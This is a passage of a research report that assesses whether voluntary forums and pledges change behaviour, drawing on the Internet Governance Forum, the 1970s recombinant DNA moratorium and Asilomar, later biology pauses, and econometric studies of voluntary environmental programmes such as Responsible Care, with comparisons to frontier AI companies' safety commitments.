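Community networks are small networks that local people own and run, often in places where commercial providers see no profit. They need permission to operate and sometimes access to radio spectrum, and licensing rules written for large companies can shut them out.

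The forum's coalition on community connectivity grew out of discussions at the 2015 meeting. Between 2016 and 2023, community networks came up in 118 sessions. Caeiro and colleagues report that Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico introduced a licence for such networks, and that Kenya committed to supporting about 100 of them from a fund for extending access. One interviewee said that some of the forum's recommendations in Latin America "actually became law".

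The best-documented case is in Brazil, where the telecoms regulator, Anatel, cited the manual written by the forum's coalition when it announced its recognition of community networks in 2020. An official citation is much better evidence than a participant's recollection, since it shows that the material reached the people making the decision. Anatel might still have made the same decision without the manual, because regulators often settle on a policy first and then look for a reputable document to cite.

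Mexico is a weaker case. Its 2014 telecommunications law provided for non-profit "social use" licences, including for indigenous communities, before the coalition existed. The forum had discussed community networks since 2008, so it may have played some part, but campaigners in Mexico had been building networks and pressing for legal recognition there.

Money is again a rival explanation. Canadian and Swedish development agencies funded early work on community networks in 2016, and the Internet Society gave more than $3.1 million to 85 networks between 2020 and 2024, or about $36,000 each. An interviewee said that visibility at the forum attracted donors, whose support made more projects possible. If so, the funding was partly a result of the forum, because without it those agencies might have spent the money on something other than community networks.

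With these licences, governments let new operators into the market. Neither report shows that established telephone companies began serving remote areas or changed how they treated small networks.

### Security practices among network operators

ICANN and the Internet Society also credit the forum with helping to improve internet security. Network operators announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement, whether a mistake or an attack, can send traffic to the wrong place. Nine operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), an initiative that asks operators to follow practices that prevent this. It now has more than 1,000 participants.

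The forum seems to have played a small part in MANRS. The Internet Society launched the initiative and supports it with training and an observatory that measures what networks do. The forum held workshops and mentioned MANRS in a 2019 report on cybersecurity agreements. ICANN and the Internet Society say this helped to raise awareness and extend the initiative's reach, but they identify no operator that joined because of a session. The participant count measures how many operators have signed up, not how many filter out false routes.

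DNSSEC, a second security measure, allows a rough comparison of adoption with and without an enforceable rule. It is a set of extensions to the domain name system that helps computers detect forged answers. By April 2025, 93% of top-level domains, the endings such as .org or .ke, had adopted it, but only 66% of country-code domains had. The forum promoted DNSSEC to everyone, but ICANN also requires it in its contracts with the companies that run newer generic endings. ICANN has no comparable power over country-code operators. Those operators also vary more in money and skills, so the contracts may not account for the whole difference. Still, the 93% figure, which the Internet Society's press release lists among the report's key findings, is due in large part to an enforceable rule, and the 66% figure is closer to what persuasion, training and self-interest achieved without one.

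### The handover of the domain name system

ICANN maintains the central records of domain names and internet addresses, a job known as the IANA functions. It used to do this under a contract with the American government, the arrangement that had caused so much dispute in Tunis. On 14 March 2014 the United States announced that it would give up its role and asked the internet community for a transition plan. The handover took place on 30 September 2016.

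Caeiro and colleagues count this as an indirect impact, and their case is reasonable. Formal negotiations had gone badly. At a UN telecommunications conference in 2012, the United States and 55 other countries walked out or refused to sign new regulations, partly because they disagreed over who should govern the internet. The forum, by contrast, had discussed the management of domain names and addresses year after year without any side having to win the argument. A civil society interviewee doubted that the handover would have happened without the forum, but said it was not the only reason.

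The most useful testimony comes from a North American government official, who was describing their own work rather than guessing at other people's motives. The official said they used the meetings to hear objections and test ideas, then reflected what they heard in policy recommendations. Comparing drafts from before and after a meeting could confirm this account.

The timing, though, suggests that the forum did more to prepare people for the decision than to bring it about. Mentions of IANA in the forum's annual reports peaked in 2014, the year of the announcement, and the organisers rearranged that September's programme to discuss it. The American government had been reducing its control for years. In 2009 it replaced an earlier agreement with one that let the wider community review ICANN's work. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made the government's special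 role much harder to defend abroad. These events seem to explain the timing of the decision better than the forum does.

After the handover, the annual report stopped mentioning the subject. Caeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that everyone had accepted the result, but people may also have stopped arguing because they could no longer change it.

Even if the forum deserves a large share of the credit, the handover changed who supervised ICANN and brought new ways to hold it to account. The domain name system was meant to keep working as before, and ordinary network operators didn't have to do anything differently. The handover is a good example of a forum easing a political settlement, but it offers little evidence about whether a forum can get a company to give up something profitable.

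### What changed at the platforms

The evidence is thinnest for large online platforms, the companies most like today's AI developers. Both have many users, move quickly and make products that outsiders struggle to inspect.

One of the forum's working groups took up online violence against women, which was a topic in sessions from 2016 to 2021. Caeiro and colleagues write that the debate "sparked action by the private sector". The interviewee they quote in support, from an African civil society group, made the weaker claim that the work made platforms aware they should be more concerned and gave campaigners a chance to engage with them. Caeiro and colleagues don't identify a company, product or date for the action. Awareness may have led to better reporting tools or faster removal of abuse, but confirming this would require checking what the platforms did and when. The interviewee also worried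 that the work had encouraged well-meant laws that could cause problems in some countries.

The second claim concerns the Christchurch Call, a set of pledges by governments and platforms to curb terrorist content online after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. A private-sector interviewee said that the forum's most tangible impact was on how the Call and an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, evolved. The interviewee pointed in particular to conversations at the Berlin meeting in November 2019. Leaders had launched the Call six months earlier, so those conversations can't have produced the original pledges, but they may have influenced who took part later and in what role. Even if they did, that wouldn't show whether the pledges changed what platforms removed.

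A third way the forum may influence companies is by educating the people who regulate them. Brazilian members of parliament attended the Berlin meeting, where they heard about the European Union's plans for regulating platforms and met experts from their own country. According to a civil society interviewee, one of the members wrote a draft law on disinformation a year later, and the members invited some of those experts to the first drafting meetings. This account is specific enough to check, but even if it is accurate, a draft law doesn't change a platform's behaviour unless it passes or the company fears that it will.

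Companies find the forum useful. A small European firm said the forum let it talk to people in countries where it had no office. A private-sector interviewee from Latin America called it a good "containment box", because issues such as content moderation and algorithmic transparency could come up there before regulators took them up. This could mean that companies hear about problems early and have time to fix them, or that they value a place where criticism can circulate without leading to a rule. The interviewee mentioned the chance to discuss these issues freely, but gave no example of a company changing something as a result.

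The topics discussed at the forum suggest that companies' actions often shaped its agenda. Disinformation became a major subject in 2017, after the 2016 American election had drawn wide attention to it. Sessions on AI multiplied in 2023, after ChatGPT's public release. Caeiro and colleagues reasonably see this as evidence that the forum responds promptly to new issues, but it also means that companies had often released the technology, and sometimes done damage, before the forum discussed it much.

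### Is it just a talking shop?

Critics have complained about the forum's lack of results since its early years. Jeremy Malcolm, a lawyer who wrote a book on the forum in 2008, argued that it was not fulfilling the part of its mandate on recommendations, and proposed reforms that would let it produce them. In *Networks and States* (2010), the political scientist Milton Mueller traced the fight over whether the forum would discuss the management of domain names and addresses. The Tunis Agenda lists this among the forum's tasks, but the subject was too sensitive to be a main theme at the first meeting. On this view, the forum was weak partly because of its own choices, since its mandate allowed it to say more than it did.

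The forum's defenders reply that people speak honestly because nothing is at stake. Several people interviewed for *Net Effects* made this point. One, from the technical community in Asia, said that government and industry representatives are more willing to engage when nobody is negotiating a document. Another thought the forum was valuable because it had no decision-making power.

This is believable, but it is probably truer of informal conversations than of the sessions. The forum must publish its proceedings, and Caeiro and colleagues had access to nearly 1,000 workshop transcripts. A company lawyer who expects a transcript has good reason to be careful. One interviewee's best example of candour was a 15-minute conversation with a Mexican senator on the stairs.

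The best argument for the forum's defenders is the collapse of the 2012 telecommunications talks, where negotiating a binding text hardened positions. The comparison is not quite fair, because a meeting that decides nothing can't break down in the same way. Still, people kept talking at the forum while formal diplomacy failed, and this may have made the later handover easier.

Candour also helps with only some problems. Network operators who talked frankly about exchange points could each save money by cooperating, so once they trusted each other they had a reason to act. But a platform company that admits in private that its recommendation system spreads harmful material still earns money from it. Regulators, journalists or the company's own staff might learn of the problem through honest discussion, and could then put pressure on the company.

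Caeiro and colleagues suggest giving the forum's results more political weight, because other institutions too often ignore them. That would answer some of the critics, but it would also give governments and companies more reason to watch what they say, which could reduce the candour that the study's interviewees valued.

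## Did scientists' meetings change what laboratories do?

Many of the people at a scientists' meeting can stop an experiment themselves, whereas most people who attend the Internet Governance Forum don't decide how a network or a platform operates. Biologists stopped experiments in the 1970s, and later scientists followed their example in trying to restrain flu research, the editing of human embryos and AI.

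### An experiment stopped by a phone call

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus was known to cause tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria could spread the genes to people, and telephoned Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, to object. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz told Berg she would not continue the project. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn.

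Pollack had no power over Berg, so this is a clear case of a conversation changing what a laboratory did. The change probably also contributed to Berg's group losing its lead. By October 1973 another of his students, John Morrow, had cloned frog DNA in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were outside the group. Morrow thought frog DNA was much less likely to raise safety concerns. Berg learned of the work only after they had finished it, and was upset that his group had fallen behind.

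### The moratorium of 1974

By then other biologists were also worried. Participants at a conference in June 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and a small group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The group also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee.

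The best evidence that the letter changed anyone's work concerns Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama. A month after the letter appeared, he sent its signatories a 16-page memorandum, quoted in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). He pledged to stop the experiments of the first kind that he was then carrying out and not to start any of the second.

Other laboratories seem to have followed the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, says only that there were no known violations, which is the safer claim because nobody was inspecting laboratories. The moratorium was also modest, since it lasted about seven months and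 did not cover most recombinant DNA research.

Biologists did not always keep safety promises in this period. From 1972 the NIH shared certain hybrid viruses only with outside researchers who signed a memorandum of understanding about the hazards, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. The moratorium probably did better partly because violations were hard to hide. A scientist who did a forbidden experiment would want to publish the result, but a published paper would not reveal careless handling of a virus.

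### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 restrained research but also ended a moratorium on it. On the last morning, the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and almost everyone agreed. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium and now wanted it to end without the strict categories that one working group had proposed.

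Fear of outside control helped the scientists agree. The evening before, lawyers had told the scientists how courts might hold them liable for accidents, and one lawyer suggested that the Secretary of Labor could end up with final authority over their research. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

The next day a new NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support, so Asilomar's advice was purely voluntary for those laboratories for about a day. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), these at first bound only NIH-supported research, but other federal agencies then agreed to make the scientists they funded follow them too.

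### How laboratories behaved under the guidelines

In early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco each cloned a rat gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan accepts that they began by mistake. However, one of them, Axel Ullrich, had known since 4 February that the carrier was uncertified, and Yi writes that work on the clones continued after that. That October The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. But if the dates are right, Ullrich destroyed the clones on 19 March, six weeks after he knew the carrier was uncertified.

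In May, the laboratory's leaders announced the cloning of the insulin gene without mentioning the breach. The public learned of it only in September, from a reporter at *Science*, and the NIH took no further action. The breach created no extra hazard, because the carrier proved safer than the alternatives, but it shows how scientists treated the rules when racing each other. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory, at the same university, who wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

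Funders were harsher in other cases. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had helped to write the guidelines but thought the dangers were imaginary. When an environmental group found that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, Thomas lost access to his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators then cleared him, and everyone they interviewed in his laboratory said he had followed the rules. This is good evidence that the guidelines influenced even people whom the scientific discussion had not persuaded.

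The most serious offender was Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles who in 1980 put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. Cline resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to new funding proposals. Cook-Deegan counts only the San Francisco and Cline cases as known violations, but the Associated Press' *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* reported that Samuel Ian Kennedy, a researcher in San Diego, also acknowledged accidentally cloning a virus in breach of the guidelines. Since a reporter had to uncover the San Francisco breach, there may well have been other violations.

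### Companies outside federal funding

The guidelines did not bind companies that used only private money. Cook-Deegan writes that privately funded researchers followed them anyway, and many companies voluntarily sent details of their work to the NIH for approval. One reason to comply was the threat of legislation. Congress was considering two bills to regulate the research in March 1977, fourteen more followed over the next few years, and people in Washington thought a law inevitable. Another reason was that Stanford, which was patenting the basic technique, said it would require companies that licensed it to follow the guidelines, though Yi finds little evidence that this controlled what they did.

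Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, changed its plans because of the rules. Cloning the human insulin gene from natural DNA required a laboratory with the highest containment level. Boyer didn't want to work in one, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists to build an artificial version of the gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. One of those chemists, Arthur Riggs, later confirmed that the controversy had changed the plan. The company used the method to produce insulin in 1978.

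Using an artificial gene avoided the guidelines' strict rules on natural DNA, but it also avoided the risk that had prompted them, that natural DNA might carry unknown viruses. Genentech is an imperfect example of a company beyond the NIH's reach, because it did its early insulin work in Boyer's university laboratory.

### What the meetings did and what the funding did

The moratorium is the best test of what scientists can achieve by talking, because no funding rule applied yet. But the scientists who signed the letter were leaders of a field in which researchers judged each other's grant applications, so anyone who defied them had reason to worry about their next grant.

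For the period after February 1975, it is much harder to say what laboratories would have done without the funding condition. The Thomas case suggests the condition mattered, and so does the casual attitude in San Francisco, where researchers bent rules their own profession had written. But the NIH might not have had those rules so soon without the scientists. It created its committee in October 1974, after Berg's group asked for one, and Fredrickson says a report written for Asilomar became a template for the committee's later recommendations. The NIH was already becoming more careful about hybrid viruses, so it would probably have regulated this research eventually.

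Berg's small group deserves more of the credit than it usually gets. It had stopped the riskiest work and persuaded the funder to get involved before the conference settled the details and gave them wide support.

### Why biologists accepted restraint

Several features of the field made restraint easier. Few laboratories could do this work, and their leaders knew each other. Most laboratories in the United States depended on the NIH, which could withhold support, and scientists were already used to taking guidance from NIH committees, according to the National Library of Medicine. Peterson (2010) points out in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that laboratory workers would be the first to face any hazard. Scientists also wanted to keep control. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers feared a public debate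 would bring "crippling restrictions".

Scientists also lost little by waiting at first, and the NIH began relaxing the rules in late 1978 as evidence of safety built up. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken them more often if the rules had been more burdensome or scientifically doubtful. All the known breaches came after the commercial race began, although by then there were also more rules to break.

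Some scientists were unhappy with the result. Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, quotes Watson calling the moratorium a "silly emotional response". In 1977 Berg, who was by then caught up in the fight over legislation, told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues.

### Criticism of Asilomar

Berg chose the final guest list, and most of those invited were molecular biologists. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not invite him. Members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer moratorium. The conference never formally discussed the letter. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military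 uses and the genetic engineering of humans.

Commercial interests also got little attention. Stanford had applied for its patent on behalf of Cohen and Boyer in November 1974, during the moratorium. Both men had signed the letter calling for the moratorium. At Asilomar, Robert Helling, who had worked with them, asked Cohen about the patent, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree in three and a half days, but it meant they settled how to do the research safely without asking who would own it or what it was for. *Taking responsibility*, an assessment written for the fiftieth anniversary, concludes that this kind of self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually leads to distrust.

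Ordinary citizens could have handled the technical questions at Asilomar. When Harvard planned a new laboratory, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed nine residents with no expertise in the subject, who spent six months studying the risks. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* found that their recommendations did not differ substantially from the NIH guidelines. The residents may have been influenced by those guidelines, which already existed. Still, the public's absence from Asilomar seems to have affected the choice of subjects more than the safety rules.

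### The pause in bird flu research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced on 20 January 2012 that they would pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted until January 2013, when 40 researchers declared it over, arguing that governments and health bodies had had time to review the risks. They said that scientists should keep waiting if their country had not yet settled its rules or if they relied on American funding.

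The researchers continued the pause well beyond the 60 days they had promised, and no breach seems to have come to light. But the pause set the two leading teams back less than it might have, because they had already done the disputed experiments, which they published during 2012. The Intercept (2022) reports that the same NIH institute had paid for work in both laboratories, so both teams also had good reason to avoid displeasing it.

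As in 1975, funders then took control. In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for some experiments of this kind. In 2017 it replaced that policy with a special review of research likely to create dangerous new traits in viruses that could cause a pandemic (The Intercept, 2022).

Funding conditions also have weaknesses. An NIH official told The Intercept that the agency wanted to be "cautious about when we use that stick", meaning the threat to end a grant. The conditions can also miss work that somebody else pays for. Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that a team at Boston University made a hybrid coronavirus without telling the NIH institute that funded some of its research. The team's director said they had not used the institute's money for that part.

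### Genome editing and He Jiankui

Some of the biologists from the 1970s tried the same approach again when gene editing became easy. In 2015 Berg and Baltimore were among those who called on scientists not to edit human embryos intended for pregnancy, and that December an international summit in Washington agreed. Its organisers said that going ahead would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

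In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The news broke just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, where he defended the work on stage. The organisers condemned it but had no way to punish him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited human embryos a crime. A third summit, in London in 2023, repeated that the practice was unacceptable for the time being.

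The summits failed to stop He Jiankui. It is hard to know whether they stopped anyone else, because many countries already restricted such work, and a scientist who held back after 2015 may have been obeying the law. Two decades earlier, Cook-Deegan reported that every country that had explicitly addressed inherited genetic changes had chosen to constrain them. Germany had made them a crime, while the NIH committee refused to consider proposals.

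He Jiankui's case also shows why a request to abstain can be fragile. If one laboratory had broken the 1974 moratorium, the others could still have reduced the total risk by holding back. The genome editing summits were trying to prevent the birth of any edited child, so one scientist was enough to defeat their aim.

### The 2017 Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre. They produced 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of participants supported. More than a thousand AI researchers signed them, along with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

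There is no good public evidence that a company delayed a model or dropped a project because of the principles. The closest candidate is OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with another careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. This promise resembles the principle on cooperation, but OpenAI's founders had talked about the dangers of a race before 2017. The charter is also a published promise, not a change in how the company built anything.

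The principles were also too vague to require a particular change. Curtiss could read the 1974 letter and see which of his experiments he had to stop. An AI researcher who signed in 2017 could carry on with almost any project and sincerely believe that it met the principles. There was also no funder ready to make the principles a condition of funding the next day.

### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

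| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Yes | Yes |
| A shared funder that can withhold money | Yes, in the United States | No |
| Delay costs little | Yes, at first | No |
| Outsiders can see the work | Mostly, because scientists publish | Only in part |
| The request names specific work to stop | Yes | Rarely |
| Fear of outside rules | Yes | Varies with politics |

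The small number of AI companies helps, because they can all meet and watch one another. But no single body pays for their work. Chip suppliers, cloud providers or governments that buy AI could in principle attach safety conditions to what they sell or buy, as the NIH did with grants. They would need to agree on the conditions, though, and suppliers would lose business by enforcing them.

The AI companies' commercial position is closer to that of the laboratories racing to produce insulin in 1977 than to that of the laboratories of 1974. A company can use a powerful model internally without publishing anything about it, so it could break a promise for some time before anyone outside noticed. The pause commitments made in Seoul resemble the 1974 moratorium, but each company decides for itself which risks would trigger a pause.

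Restraint in AI may also become harder to sustain over time. Biologists gradually found that recombinant DNA was less dangerous than they had feared, so following the rules became less burdensome. AI companies keep building more capable models, and the precautions they have promised could become more burdensome just as breaking those promises becomes more profitable.

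## What do controlled studies of voluntary programmes in other industries show?

Economists who study voluntary environmental programmes have much more data than historians of recombinant DNA, who have to work from a few laboratories and a handful of known breaches. Since 1987, American manufacturers above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they have promised to cut them. Researchers can therefore follow companies that joined a programme for years and compare them with similar companies that stayed out, which studies of the AI pledges have not done.

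### How the comparisons work

To estimate whether a voluntary programme reduced pollution, researchers take the change in members' pollution after they joined and subtract the change among non-members, as in the earlier worked comparison of signatories and non-signatories. Industry bodies still publish figures for members alone. For example, the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that its members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. That could be good or bad, depending on what happened at other chemical companies.

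Matching is a way of choosing which non-members to compare with members. For each member, the researcher looks for a non-member of about the same size, in the same line of business, that polluted about as much at the start. If there are too many characteristics to match one by one, the researcher can use them to estimate how likely each company was to join, and then pair members with non-members that had similar chances.

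In *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (2007), Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used confidential census records to build a comparison group for two American climate programmes. They concluded that the programmes changed manufacturers' spending on fuel and electricity by no more than 10%, and probably by less than 5%.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already poor, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme and required its members to take part.

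The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to reduce their waste continually, for example, but each chose its own target. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

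King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined the programme tended to be large and well known, and dirtier than others in the same business.

Before the programme began, the association's members and other chemical companies were cutting emissions at about the same rate. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points, while members' rose by 1.7 points. Membership is therefore estimated to have reduced the yearly rate of improvement by 9.1 points.

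When King and Lenox measured each company against its own sector and allowed for permanent differences between companies, members still improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were fairly confident that members had not improved faster, but much less confident that membership had made them worse.

The chemical industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A trade association could credit Responsible Care with this fall, and it might be partly right. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it, which then improved. A comparison of members with non-members would count that improvement against the programme.

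### How an apparent success disappears

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. In the raw figures, the average fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000 at plants owned by Responsible Care members and by 2.6% a year at other plants. Ten years at those rates would cut pollution per employee by 72% at members' plants and by 23% at the others.

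But members' plants were larger and dirtier to begin with. Dirty plants tend to improve faster whoever owns them, partly because they still have cheap fixes available and partly because an especially bad year is usually followed by a more normal one. A few very dirty plants can also lower the average a lot when they clean up.

Among plants of similar size, in the same branch of the industry, that polluted equally the year before, members' plants were about 20% dirtier than non-members', so the programme now looks like a failure rather than a success.

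A comparison that adjusts for size and location could still be misleading, because it can't account for what companies expected. Those that expected trouble cutting pollution may have joined to deflect scrutiny, and their plants would then have polluted more whether or not they joined. Economists therefore look for an instrument, which is something that affects whether a company joins but affects pollution in no other way.

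Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that companies join Responsible Care as a whole, while each plant has its own pollution. If, for example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey persuades Dow to join, its Louisiana plant is enrolled too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If Responsible Care works, plants enrolled this way should become cleaner.

Another instrument was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. For a typical plant, earlier membership raised the chance of participating from 7% to 40%. If participation cut pollution by 10%, plants owned by earlier members should have polluted about 3.3% less than otherwise similar plants (10% of the 33-point difference). Gamper-Rabindran and Finger combined several such instruments and found no reduction in pollution from participation.

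| Comparison | Pollution per employee at members' plants |
|---|---|
| Raw trend, 1990–2000 | Fell 11.8% a year, against 2.6% at other plants |
| Similar plants with the same pollution the year before | About 20% higher |
| The same, with instruments for who joined | 3% to 5% higher, not distinguishable from zero |

The 95% confidence interval for the programme's effect on a plant's emissions ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Even a 2% reduction would be small, since pollution per employee was falling by about 6% a year across all the plants.

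Selection made this programme look less effective than it was, because the companies that joined seem to have been the ones that found it hardest to improve. Adjusting for selection can therefore raise a programme's estimated effect, although people often assume that the keenest companies sign up first and that adjusting will always lower the estimate.

The method's weak point is its assumption that know-how does not spread between plants with the same owner. Dow, for example, might well send its New Jersey engineers to Louisiana. The estimates also changed as the work developed. In the final version, published in 2013 with a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the two economists estimated that membership raised pollution per employee by 15.1%. This variation makes it hard to be sure of an increase, but none of the estimates gives much reason to expect a substantial reduction.

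### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, launched in 1991, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. Unlike Responsible Care, it had numerical targets and deadlines, and the government could check progress using reports that companies already had to file.

Emissions did fall, and in 1999 the economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon credited the programme with part of the decline. In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) re-examined companies from 19 industry groups that had been invited by the agency to join in 1991. They concluded that the decline between 1991 and 1995 came from a trend independent of the programme, although the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters. Their 2011 study of individual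 facilities also found little sign that the programme worked.

Much of the dispute is about whether Khanna and Damon separated the programme's effect from the general decline in emissions. Innes and Sam (2008) report the argument that Khanna and Damon's favourable result disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between years.

Innes and Sam, along with several other teams, nevertheless found that 33/50 reduced pollution. The sceptics seem to have the better case about the first study, but economists have not settled whether the programme had any effect. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to evaluate an AI pledge, because 33/50 had a clear target, public data and a large pool of non-members for comparison.

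### The UN Global Compact

The Global Compact is more like an AI summit pledge than either of these programmes. Companies publicly commit to broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The United Nations relies on shared norms and companies learning from each other. It removes companies that don't submit progress reports, but doesn't remove them for lack of progress.

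Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, studied almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using several methods to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join the UN Global Compact. Members did worse than non-members on the fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, which are expensive to improve, and improved only on more superficial ones.

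This is close to what Meyer and Rowan's account of symbolic adoption predicts. Measuring only the cheap improvements would have made the Global Compact look like a success.

### What the reviews concluded

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary programmes published between 1999 and 2007, counting only changes in measurable outcomes such as pollution, recycling or time spent in breach of regulations. The results were disappointing, the trade magazine Environmental Protection reported in *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008). Darnall blamed some participants for taking the credit without pursuing the goals, but also thought the goals were weak. Companies outside the programmes may have set themselves harder goals.

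Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited a book of case studies of seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In *Resources* (2007), their research institute's magazine, they wrote that "truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements is lacking", though they were more positive about modest improvements. They found it hard to recommend voluntary programmes to anyone who wanted major changes in behaviour. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, they concluded that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory rules.

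These reviews are not independent of the studies above, since they draw on the same few American programmes. For example, 33/50 was one of Morgenstern and Pizer's seven cases. The reviews do not seem to have greatly discouraged governments from running such programmes. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied Performance Track, a later Environmental Protection Agency scheme, and warned of its "severe limits" in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2014). The agency was then still running dozens of voluntary programmes.

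### Do outside audits make the difference?

King and Lenox suggested, based on Responsible Care, that self-regulation may need penalties administered by outsiders who know enough to judge each company's performance. Many people have since repeated this suggestion, and the industry has partly followed it. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits this research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

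In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member's management system (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007.

This was an unusually good test because existing members did not individually choose when their audits began. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. They found no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found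 no significant effect.

One likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, without requiring any particular level of emissions. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so even strict audits would have added less.

The best evidence for audits comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A facility documents how it manages its effects on the environment, and an outside auditor certifies the system. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. In a companion paper covering nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that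 certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without joining.

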